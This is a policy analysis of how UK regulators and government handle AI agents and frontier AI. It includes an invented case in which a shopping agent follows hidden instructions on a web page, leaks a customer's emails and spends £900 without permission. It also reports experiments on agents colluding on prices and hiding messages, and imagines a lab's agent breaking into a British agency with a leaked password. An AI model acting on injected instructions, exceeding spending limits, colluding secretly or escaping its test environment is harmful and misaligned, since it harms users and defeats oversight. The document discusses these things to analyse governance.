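Suppose a Canadian company builds a shopping agent on another developer's frontier model and sells it in Britain. Mrs Evans, who lives in Cardiff, gives the agent access to her email and debit card. She asks it to find a washing machine for no more than £400 and to check with her before buying.

The agent recommends a machine that it says has a five-year guarantee, but the guarantee lasts one year. The shop selling it secretly pays the Canadian company a commission. While comparing prices, the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions from a criminal, follows them, and sends her address and some of her emails to the criminal. It then spends £900 on a different machine without asking her.

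The CMA deals with the false guarantee and the hidden commission. Consumer law bans companies from making misleading claims or omitting important information, and it applies to foreign companies that target British consumers. The CMA could fine the company and order it to compensate customers. But it concentrates on widespread harm, so it is unlikely to open a case over one washing machine. Mrs Evans may have to pursue her own claim against the company or the shop.

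The leaked emails are a matter for the ICO. AI agents are well known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions like these, so the company will struggle to justify having no protection against them. It normally has 72 hours to report such a leak to the ICO, which can order it to improve its security or fine it. Mrs Evans can also claim compensation in court. The ICO might pursue the model's developer too, depending on whether the developer handled her data and how much say it had over how the data was used.

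Mrs Evans should first ask her bank to refund the £900. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and the FCA can act against a bank that ignores the rules. It is unclear whether she authorised this payment, because she told the agent to ask her first but also gave it her card, and the bank saw a purchase with the correct details. The regulations deal much more clearly with a thief than with a customer's own software exceeding its instructions. If the bank refuses a refund, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA could act against the Canadian company only if it was providing a regulated payment service, which depends on how the agent made the payment.

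Ofcom may have no role in the case. Ashurst's *DRCF* points out that an agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search service. Its provider would then have to reduce the risk of users coming across fraud, but Ofcom would not get Mrs Evans her money back.

None of the four regulators is responsible for the general safety of the model the agent runs on. If the agent ignored her spending limit because of a flaw in that model, other products built on it could have the same flaw. The ICO could demand changes to protect personal data, but no regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model just because it disobeys instructions. The ICO might see the flaw as a data leak and the FCA might see it as a disputed payment, so they would have to share information to notice that the cases were connected.

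## How does the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum coordinate the regulators?

The CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom use the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to compare plans, publish joint work and occasionally advise a company together. The DRCF has no statutory powers, so it cannot order a member to act, fine a company or decide a case. If one flaw in an AI model causes both a data leak and a disputed payment, the DRCF can help two regulators notice the connection, but each still has to act under its own law.

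### A voluntary forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom formed the DRCF in July 2020 because online platforms were causing problems that fell under more than one regulator's remit. For example, Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from one website to another, from its browser. This could improve privacy, which the ICO regulates, but it could also harm competition, which the CMA regulates, because Google's rivals in advertising relied on the cookies more than Google did. The CMA opened a case in 2021, worked on it with the ICO and accepted binding promises from Google in 2022. The DRCF exists to encourage this kind of cooperation, but the decision was the CMA's to make.

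The DRCF is "a voluntary forum", according to the FCA, which was an observer at first and became a full member in April 2021. The chief executives of the four member regulators take turns as chair. Sarah Cardell of the CMA was chair in 2025/26, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The DRCF also has its own chief executive, Kate Jones, and a small central team, but the members' staff do much of the work. The members share the running costs, and outside money sometimes pays for a project. For example, the DRCF received £800,000 in September 2025 for a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, according to its *News & Events* page.

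The Acts that let DRCF members demand information from companies also restrict what they may share, even with each other. Officials who disclose confidential material without a legal exception can commit an offence, so the ICO can't circulate a developer's private test results at a DRCF meeting unless an exception applies.

### What the members do together

A joint statement helps when two laws seem to conflict. A website that must keep children away from pornography has to collect personal data to check its users' ages, but data protection law requires it to keep that data to a minimum. The ICO and Ofcom therefore issued a joint statement on online safety and data protection, which the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) lists as a project.

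Shared research saves the regulators from paying for the same study several times. In 2024/25 one project covered AI assurance, which means ways of checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims. In April 2026 the DRCF (2026) revived an internal group in which staff who audit companies' AI systems share methods and discuss common problems. The group gets less attention than the published papers but may be more valuable, because people who can audit an AI system are scarce and AI companies pay them more than regulators do.

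The forum also uses horizon scanning to look further ahead. It earlier examined what quantum computing might mean for regulators, and its latest large exercise was on AI agents. Experts from the four regulators imagined futures in which agents were more or less capable and more or less widely used, then looked for places where the regulators' responsibilities would reinforce each other or conflict.

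Each year, the DRCF's members commit to a list of joint projects in a workplan and describe the results in an annual report. Outsiders can therefore see whether the DRCF did what it promised, but nobody can compel it to finish a project.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The DRCF's most ambitious experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, a service that answered companies' questions. It opened in April 2024 for a one-year pilot. The consultancy EY Seren had recommended a single point of contact for businesses that had to deal with several regulators, and the DRCF's *New Report* (2023) credits that research with securing government funding. Companies could apply if they had a new digital product that offered some public benefit and raised questions for at least two DRCF members.

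One regulator led on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the text. The advice was free, informal and non-binding, so it did not rule out later enforcement. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
| Partial help | 11 |
| Published case studies | 8 |
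| Time taken for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days, against a target of eight weeks |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

That is about £63,000 for each company helped, or £141,000 for each full answer. A permanent service would probably cost less per answer, since the total includes one-off costs such as designing the Hub. Low demand was part of the problem. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn, yet only 30 companies applied in the year, most of them small.

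The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, which evaluated the pilot for the DRCF, found that companies understood the rules better and felt more confident after getting advice. One applicant said it would otherwise have launched in Britain without knowing what rules existed. Another made Britain a priority market. But these findings rest mostly on the impressions of a few companies that had received free help. The evaluators also found that some applicants did not know enough about regulation to ask a useful question, and others had expected faster answers. They recommended a modest expansion, with short "regulatory sprints" on particular subjects alongside the advice.

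The delays are perhaps the most useful finding. The quickest answer took more than 13 weeks, even though the regulators had volunteered for the project and directors from all four met every fortnight to deal with problems. Some of that time was spent working out what the applicant was asking, and some waiting for regulators to finish their own guidance. The regulators also had different approval procedures and views on how much risk to take in giving advice. The DRCF accepted that "fully cohesive responses" remained an ambition.

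### From answering questions to asking them

In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time, starting with agentic AI. In a call for views from 10 October to 6 November, the DRCF asked businesses where the rules were unclear, including on liability, data protection and copyright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened consultation*. It then held a webinar, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh.

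In April 2026 the DRCF (2026) published eight lessons from these discussions. Companies wanted the regulators to agree common standards for everything a customer does through an agent, from the first request to the final payment. They also complained that agents act faster than anyone can check them. One of their more practical ideas was that an agent's authority should expire when its task ends. For example, an agent asked to find a mortgage would lose permission to act once the customer had one, so it could not keep searching through the customer's finances.

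The new Hub can reach more companies than the pilot did, and its discussions don't need legal approval from four organisations. But most of the activities reported from its first series help regulators hear from industry. The DRCF still intends to offer informal advice, which would help a start-up with a specific legal problem more than a roundtable would, even if the answer came slowly.

### The agentic AI paper

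The DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026, drawing on its workshops and the call for views. In it, the regulators define an AI agent as an "increasingly autonomous" service that can directly affect the real world, and agentic AI as a system of such agents that interact to achieve their objectives. In a travel system, for example, a supervising agent might wait until one agent has booked a hotel before telling another to book the flights. The definitions cover older kinds of AI, such as recommendation software, as well as language models. They apply only to the paper, because the regulators did not try to agree on a common definition for their own work.

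To show how their responsibilities overlap, the regulators imagined a large shop with an AI assistant that recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds.

| Regulator | What might concern it |
|---|---|
| ICO | The assistant uses customers' purchase histories and decides alone whether to offer them credit |
| FCA | It recommends store credit or insurance |
| Ofcom | It collects information from several websites, which could make it a search service |
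| CMA | It wrongly refuses refunds, steers customers away from rivals or helps competitors coordinate prices |

Three of the four overlaps are plausible, but the case for involving Ofcom is a little strained. The regulators say that the assistant does not offer general comparisons across other shops' websites, but then justify involving Ofcom by supposing that the assistant takes prices from those sites.

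All four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents and that a company remains responsible for complying when an agent acts on its behalf. Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy, reads the paper as evidence of gaps that regulation by sector "was not built to address". Both views can be right. Every relevant law may apply to the shop's assistant, but one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the payment tool. If the agents combine customer data without human involvement, it may be hard to tell which company is responsible for protecting the data. A customer may not know where to complain, and an error by one agent can spread to others before anyone finds the source.

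Businesses and others who answered the call for views asked the regulators to clarify who is responsible at each stage, and to consider the duties of companies that develop the underlying models. The paper suggests keeping better records of what each agent did, and perhaps using other agents to monitor them, but it does not divide liability between the companies. Dividing liability would require guidance from the individual regulators, court decisions or a new law.

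The regulators also describe experiments in which language-model agents kept prices high without being told to cooperate. Other research suggests that AI systems can hide messages in ordinary text. In *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin called these findings "half-buried". The price experiments all used simulated markets, so they show that agents can collude but not how often they would in real markets.

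The paper discusses secret coordination mainly as a threat to competition, which is the CMA's responsibility. Less than four months later, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The regulators were right to worry about groups of agents that communicate secretly, but the damage came from hacking, which none of the four is generally responsible for.

The DRCF states on the first page that the paper does not indicate any member's current or future policy. Companies cannot rely on the paper in a dispute, and regulators cannot enforce it. To find out what they must do, companies should look to the members' own rules, such as the CMA's guidance on AI agents and the code of practice that the ICO is preparing.

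### The plan for 2026/27

The DRCF (2026) published its sixth workplan on 27 April. In it, the DRCF promises to research what consumers think about the risks of AI and to review the regulatory measures for managing those risks. A new DRCF Research Lab will coordinate the members' research programmes. In its agentic AI paper, the DRCF had also planned horizon scanning on consumer robots and on how agents might change the way people use their phones and computers.

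A&O Shearman's *UK DRCF call for input on consumer interest and AI* (2026) reports that the DRCF is gathering evidence for its consumer research on generative and agentic AI in two phases, the first of which closed on 3 July. The DRCF asked which risks people would accept in return for the benefits. In June it also asked for views on deepfakes and digital ways to prove identity, according to HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup* (2026).

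These projects could help the members write better rules, and the review of existing measures could be especially useful if it identifies harms that no regulator can deal with. But the projects are about how consumers encounter AI, and none sets a test that a frontier model must pass.

### Should Parliament make them cooperate?

In December 2021 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended putting the DRCF on a statutory footing. It wanted members to have a duty to consult and cooperate with one another, and the forum to have an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts by directing its members. The committee feared that cooperation would otherwise depend too much on the goodwill of whoever ran the regulators. The government preferred to keep the arrangement voluntary.

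Giving the DRCF the power to direct its members would cause problems. Parliament gave each regulator its own duties, and companies can challenge a regulator's decisions in court or before a tribunal. If the DRCF told the ICO to drop an investigation because the CMA objected, it would be unclear who should answer for the decision, and the ICO might breach its own legal duty by obeying. Keeping the forum informal avoids these problems and lets officials share early ideas without committing their organisations to them.

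A duty to cooperate is a milder proposal, and Parliament has already created several narrow versions of it. Ofcom has to consult the ICO on its online safety codes, and the CMA has to consult other regulators before making some decisions about the largest technology companies. A general duty would protect cooperation from a future chief executive who did not value it. It would also give companies another ground for going to court, since they could argue that a regulator had not consulted other regulators properly.

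A clearer legal route for sharing confidential evidence about AI systems, and enough staff to use it, would probably help more than a legal duty to cooperate. The Hub's experience suggests that unwillingness was not the main obstacle, and a duty would not have made four sets of lawyers approve an answer more quickly. Parliament could provide the legal route without giving the DRCF any authority over its members.

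### Who is outside

Most of the regulators with some responsibility for AI are not members of the DRCF. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency deals with AI in medical devices, the Health and Safety Executive with dangerous machines at work, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination. In DSIT's invented example of the recruitment tool that rejected Ms Smith, the main legal issue was discrimination, in which no DRCF member specialises.

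The Bank of England is also outside the DRCF, but works closely with the FCA. The two run a regular survey of how financial firms use AI and jointly chair an industry group on the subject. Contact with other outside regulators is looser. The DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) includes engagement with them, and the ICO has convened a broader working group on AI. These arrangements let outsiders contribute, but only the four members decide what the DRCF works on. A larger forum would probably be slower to make decisions, since the four regulators already took a long time to agree on a letter to a start-up.

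AISI's absence from the DRCF matters most for frontier AI, because AISI often sees models before their release and the regulators usually do not. Joining the DRCF might give AISI more regular contact with the regulators. But developers might then share less with AISI, fearing that its results would reach a regulator that could fine them.

### How far this reaches frontier developers

The DRCF has very little influence over how companies build frontier models, because its members have few powers over that work and it cannot give them more. The businesses it has worked with most closely are also further down the AI supply chain. The Thematic Hub participants whose comments it published were the software company Salesforce, the travel site Skyscanner and the start-up compostable.ai, none of which is a leading frontier developer.

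The DRCF could still help trace problems to their source. If several members received complaints about products built on the same model, they could share information through the DRCF, as far as the law allowed, and ask AISI to test the model for a common flaw.

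## How well is the government's work on AI coordinated?

Ministers can coordinate work on AI through the AI Taskforce and a new cabinet committee chaired by the Prime Minister. Both should make it easier to agree a strategy, but neither was designed for an emergency. If an AI system from abroad broke into a British public body, at least half a dozen organisations would share the response, and none of them could quickly force the developer to hand over evidence.

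### The AI Taskforce

Burnham launched the Taskforce on 24 July 2026, four days after he took office. It directs and carries out the government's AI strategy, and leads efforts to get public bodies to use AI. According to the announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity". The announcement says little about safety beyond noting AISI's move to the same office.

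The reporting lines are complicated for a small unit. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. The announcement says that Narayan "will lead the Taskforce", so he apparently leads a unit that reports to him. This may work well while everyone agrees, but if Vallance and Narayan disagree, each can take his case to the Prime Minister.

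The government's model is the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which Vallance helped create as the government's chief scientific adviser. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it during the most important negotiations and reported directly to the Prime Minister. Her team ordered several Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. The government draws the lesson that a unit with real power and a clear line to the Prime Minister can achieve extraordinary results. Markson (2026) reports in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* that Narayan promised to bring the same urgency to AI.

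The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce is only partly convincing. That taskforce had one goal, measured in doses, and billions of pounds to spend on it. The AI Taskforce has several goals, which can conflict when a department needs to delay a new tool to make it safe. It also depends on other departments for data centres (BIST) and the Government Digital Service (DCMS).

### The cabinet committee

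On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which the Prime Minister's Office said was meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement named him as chair but named no other members. The committee will need the ministers for business, online safety, foreign affairs, policing, defence and public spending, because each controls something the AI minister does not.

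Its main advantage over the Taskforce is that its decisions bind the whole government. It could, for example, decide whether a developer that refuses to let AISI test its models should still get a faster grid connection for a data centre. Narayan can only argue about that with his colleagues.

The committee's authority comes from the Prime Minister's recent interest in AI. In July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. A busier or less interested Prime Minister could let the committee lapse.

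The government was still working out its approach on 23 September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that ministers were examining how existing institutions and regulation needed to respond to AI.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, detected a cyber attack on the night of Thursday 26 November and took many of its online services down as a precaution. That Saturday it confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

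The online service for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, returned on 2 December. About 8.4 million people were receiving the benefit in August. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. The state pension and child maintenance services were back by 4 December, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. DWP's regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, continued throughout.

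| Question | Position in early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Was it deliberate? | Yes, DWP confirmed an attempt at unauthorised access | Established |
| Did the attackers use AI? | Burnham says the speed and nature of the activity point to AI tools | Suspected |
| Who did it? | The government has named nobody, and a minister would not rule out a foreign state | Unknown |
| Did they take personal data? | DWP has found no evidence of this but is still investigating | Not settled |
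| Did they target other departments? | No 10 said on 27 November that it had no evidence of this | Not settled |
| What did it cost DWP? | DWP had made no estimate by 3 December | Unknown |

In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham first said that the activity "does indicate" an attack using AI tools, then, in the same answer, that "we are confirming" it. His office's release that day said only that the evidence "suggested" it, and IBTimes UK warned readers not to mistake this for a completed forensic finding. The attack's speed is a reasonable clue, but ordinary automated hacking tools are fast too. The government also has not said that an AI agent chose the target itself rather than helping a human attacker.

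Burnham responded by ordering an urgent investigation into the cause, asking DWP for an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government, and asking Romeo to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The last two overlap, and all three will probably need the same few experts. DWP also had to answer MPs while it was still restoring services. It said in a written answer that it had no estimate of the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

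The government already knew its systems had weaknesses. Project DROMOS, the NCSC's trial of AI for cyber defence, had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. A DCMS spokesperson said departments had fixed all the critical ones, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. Ten days before the attack, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee had called the government's plans outdated and asked for a cabinet minister for national resilience.

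Burnham said that taking services offline was part of a "well-rehearsed plan". Trevor Dearing of Illumio, which sells software to stop attackers spreading through a network, agreed that DWP had acted well. But he said in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* that such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment", because an organisation has to turn everything off if it cannot tell how far an attacker has got. Both may be right, since DWP could have carried out a good plan on systems that were hard to protect.

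### When a laboratory's agent breaks in

An intrusion by a known company's AI agent would raise different problems. For example, an agent being tested at a laboratory in California might reach the internet, find a leaked password and use it to enter the computers of a British agency that handles payments for dental treatment. The details are invented, but the example is based on a 2026 case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

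In the first hour, the agency notices thousands of strange requests from one account. Its staff cannot tell whether a criminal, a foreign state or a stray AI agent is behind them. Whether to disconnect the system is probably the most important decision of the incident, and staff can make it without asking or coordinating with anyone else.

By the third hour, the agency has told the health department, the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps departments respond to attacks. Telling both centres is slightly redundant, because they work together, as they have on the DWP attack. The law also has a gap, because the 24-hour reporting rule in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not cover government services.

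At hour six, the laboratory discovers what its agent has done. No British law clearly requires the company to warn the agency or the government, which is a second gap. The company may call AISI, which it knows from model testing. AISI will then know whose agent was responsible and the NCSC will know who the victim is, but neither will know both. An official who deals with both organisations might make the connection in minutes, but that should not depend on whom the company happens to call.

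By hour 12, several investigators want the same records. The NCSC needs to know how the agent got in, the police whether anyone committed a crime, the ICO whether patients' data was at risk, and AISI why the agent behaved as it did. The new National Agentic Security Unit could easily duplicate AISI's work. Each investigator has good reasons for its questions, but answering them all could take the agency's few technical staff the whole day.

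The widest gap appears on the second day, when the investigators need the laboratory's record of the agent's instructions and actions. The ICO can demand information, but a company that disputes its jurisdiction can delay for years, as Clearview AI did. The police can ask the American authorities to obtain the evidence, which usually takes months. Narayan and AISI can only ask the company to cooperate. A company that cares about its reputation might well do so, but it would decide what to hand over and when.

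Someone also has to speak to Washington, and too many parts of the British government could do it. The NCSC has American counterparts, AISI works with the US testing institute, the embassy deals with the State Department, and No 10 can call the White House. One British official might demand evidence about the agent while another asks for early access to the same company's next model. Neither the July nor the November announcement says who would lead. Ministers could choose someone in COBR, the government's emergency committee, which would meet if the attack spread to several departments but might not meet for a small intrusion.

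By hour 72, the agency must normally report to the ICO if the incident has put people's data at risk, and it must tell the patients promptly if the risk to them is high. Otherwise there is no general duty to tell the public. The health secretary, Narayan, the security minister and No 10 could all claim the decision on whether to go public. The NCSC would advise on whether publicity would help other attackers.

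DWP had little choice about disclosure because its websites were down. The Foreign Office had more choice when hackers got into its systems in October 2025. A minister confirmed the attack on 19 December, after The Sun had reported it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government confirms Foreign Office cyber attack* (2025). A department could even more easily keep quiet about an agent that accessed its systems without damaging anything. Burnham wants AI developers to report incidents quickly, and he would be in a better position to insist on this if his government had to do the same.

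### What the auditors found in 2024

Responsibility for AI was already divided before the 2026 reorganisation. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, published *Use of artificial intelligence in government* in March 2024. The report examined how public bodies were adopting AI but did not cover the regulation of AI companies.

The auditors found that DSIT and the Cabinet Office were both responsible for AI in the public sector, but the draft strategy did not specify which was accountable for delivering it. Oversight of AI adoption was also largely separate from oversight of wider AI policy. An earlier coordinating group closed in March 2022, and DSIT did not set up a new board until October 2023.

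The auditors also surveyed 87 public bodies. Only 21 per cent had an AI strategy, although 37 per cent were already using AI. Seventy per cent said difficulty recruiting or keeping skilled staff was a barrier.

Responsibility is clearer now that the AI Taskforce leads on adoption and directs the wider strategy, which addresses the auditors' complaint about separate arrangements. But policy and technical work are again split between departments. In early 2024 the Cabinet Office had the Incubator for AI, while DSIT led on wider AI policy. Now the Cabinet Office has the strategy, and the Incubator is in DCMS as part of the Government Digital Service.

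### Was it a mistake to abolish DSIT?

The Institute for Government thinks that breaking up DSIT risks weakening coordination. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation. DSIT could consider AI alongside other new technologies, infrastructure and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which has the Government Digital Service. All three departments that inherited DSIT's work have wider responsibilities than it had.

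Dunlop adds that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay changes and lost productivity are included, though this figure is not specific to DSIT. She also doubts that moving AI to the centre of government will speed up its adoption, because the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise public services when it was in the Cabinet Office.

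The government argued that technology should be handled alongside the economic and social policies it affects, and that AI needed a direct line to the Prime Minister. Narayan called AI "likely the most significant technology in human history" and said this was why it now had a place at the cabinet table. The point about the Prime Minister has some force, since Dunlop herself accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments, though she thinks the better answer was to give the department more support.

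Burnham could have brought the AI minister into cabinet, set up the Taskforce and chaired a committee without abolishing DSIT. His reasons for moving AI strategy to the centre are therefore better than his reasons for breaking up the department. Reversing the change now would be a further mistake, because the government would pay for two reorganisations. Dunlop is asking Burnham to demand a clearer division of responsibilities, not a reversal.

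### Four premises for coordination

The case for stronger coordination rests on four premises:

1. Shared information: no single organisation sees enough of the risks from AI to understand them alone.
2. One voice: developers are more likely to cooperate if the whole government asks them for the same things.
3. Scarce expertise: too few officials understand frontier AI for every department to have its own team.
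4. Speed: AI changes faster than departments can negotiate with one another.

If these are all true, a central body should collect the information, deal with the companies, employ the experts and settle disputes. The case for dispersal is that specialists understand their own fields best, regulators have to be independent, and reorganising takes time and money away from the work.

The premise about shared information is the strongest. In the dental example, neither AISI nor the NCSC could understand the incident without the other's information. But organisations can share information without merging, and a central team would still have to consult specialists such as the medicines regulator. Requiring AISI and the NCSC to pass urgent reports to each other within an hour would probably achieve more than moving either of them.

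A single negotiator would help ministers bargain with AI companies. At present the Prime Minister calls the heads of the labs, AISI's staff talk to the companies every day, BIST wants their data centres and the MoD wants their models. A company can therefore satisfy one part of government while disappointing another. The negotiator could link these requests, but would also decide which mattered most, and the AI Taskforce might put growth first because its remit leans that way. Regulators cannot be part of this arrangement, because the ICO, for example, must be free to investigate a company while ministers are seeking its cooperation.

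There is good evidence that expertise is scarce. The auditors' survey is from 2023, but AI companies still pay far more than the government does. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted by The Week, described Narayan as the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". It makes sense to keep the people who can test a frontier model together at AISI and lend them to departments when needed. Moving every AI specialist to the centre would make less sense, because engineers have to know a benefits system well to disconnect it safely.

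Speed is the weakest of the four arguments for central control. DWP could protect its systems quickly because it had rehearsed a plan and put it into action itself. A committee of senior ministers would have been too slow, although it may be the fastest way to end a policy dispute that would otherwise last for months. Reorganising also causes delays. When the AI Security Institute published its letter to the Prime Minister, four months after DSIT was abolished, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

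The premises therefore support a small central team that settles disputes and leads ministers' dealings with the companies, with most other work left where the specialists are, rather than another large reorganisation. The most urgent improvement is to decide in advance who leads when a foreign company's AI agent enters a British system, including who contacts the US government and who tells the public. This would cost very little, and the government could do it in its National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December.

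## Does the UK need a frontier AI law?

The UK probably needs a frontier AI law, though a narrow one would achieve more than an ambitious one. Parliament could require developers to report dangerous incidents and give AISI a legal right to test models. No current law does either. But most frontier developers train their models in the United States, so Britain's main sanction against a company that refused to comply would be to keep its products away from British customers. Labour promised a law in 2024 but has not introduced one.

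### The bill that never arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a line quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, was vaguer, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The list of bills published with it included no AI bill.

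Ministers made a firmer promise to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In May 2024, the committee had backed regulation by sector but told the next government to be ready to legislate. It also wanted ministers to name any developer that refused to let AISI test its models before release, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. In reply, the government agreed that the companies building the most powerful systems needed their own legislation, and promised to consult "shortly" and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*.

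Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later postponed the bill, ostensibly to prepare a more comprehensive one. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* reported in October 2025 that some people suspected he wanted to avoid angering the Trump administration. At the time, the industry expected a consultation within weeks. In November a minister told peers that "AI is already regulated in the UK" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). On 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham took office, another minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill".

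Burnham's ministers have sounded more willing to legislate but have not committed to doing so. In August, Narayan said regulation could follow if voluntary arrangements failed. IBTimes UK reported that he cared more about safe outcomes than about any single way of achieving them. At the Labour conference a few weeks later, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

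In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and drew a lesson from the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for expertise, but also for legal powers, because that year's Factory Act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills. AISI has over a hundred experts but no right to enter a laboratory.

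Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that incident reporting was "the most modest measure on the table" and that even this was still under consideration. A week later the government added its AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but left the details to secondary legislation.

On 30 November Burnham called for developers to report incidents quickly and accept independent checks. Both measures would be central to a frontier AI law, but he proposed them for the Manchester Compact, an international agreement his government wants before it introduces a dedicated UK law.

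### What is before Parliament

The government has no AI bill. The best-known proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than people at almost everything. UK Parliament (2026) listed it as a ten-minute rule motion, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new bill but guarantees the bill no further time. Its second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had already said that a ban on superintelligent AI was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, the bill is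 very unlikely to become law.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system in Britain could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

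The draft would also affect ordinary frontier research. It lists skills that suggest superintelligence is getting closer, such as hacking without human direction, and would criminalise deliberately making a model much better at any of them. If a model improved at one by accident, a court would presume the work had carried a substantial risk, and the case would depend on whether the developer had acted reasonably. New frontier models are usually better at hacking than their predecessors, so few companies would want to train one in Britain. The offences would also bind the Crown, which could be awkward for GCHQ and the MoD.

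The draft would ban letting AI do AI research with little human direction, the process that worries AISI's directors. A company could comply by having a person approve each main stage in advance, but this would be a real safeguard only if that person had time to understand the plans.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a gentler approach in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would create an AI Authority to look for gaps in the law and keep existing regulators consistent (Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*). The bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024 (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*), but the general election ended its progress. He introduced it again in March 2025, and it got no further than a first reading (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation)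 Bill [HL]* (2025)). In June 2026 he was still telling peers that Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Another private member's bill, from the Conservative MP Damian Hinds, would require operators of certain automated online software to register and comply with duties (UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026)). It might cover programs that collect training data from websites, but it does not address dangerous models.

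Sobel and ControlAI also wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give a minister an emergency power to shut down data centres in Britain as a last resort (ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Peers later proposed a similar power that also covered AI systems. The Cabinet Office rejected it, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking a system in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)).

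### Two committees with different laws in mind

Two parliamentary committees called for an AI bill in the second half of 2026, but they want different things. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, reported in September that regulators could not test AI systems before release or stop a release that posed unacceptable risks. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposes a single independent regulator for all AI, with lighter duties for low-risk systems. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and Parliament would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights.

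The Commons business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, focuses more on dangerous systems. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, which Byrne cited when he questioned Burnham on 30 November, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers told the committee they would not release an unsafe model. But they set different safety thresholds, and each judges whether it has met its own, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

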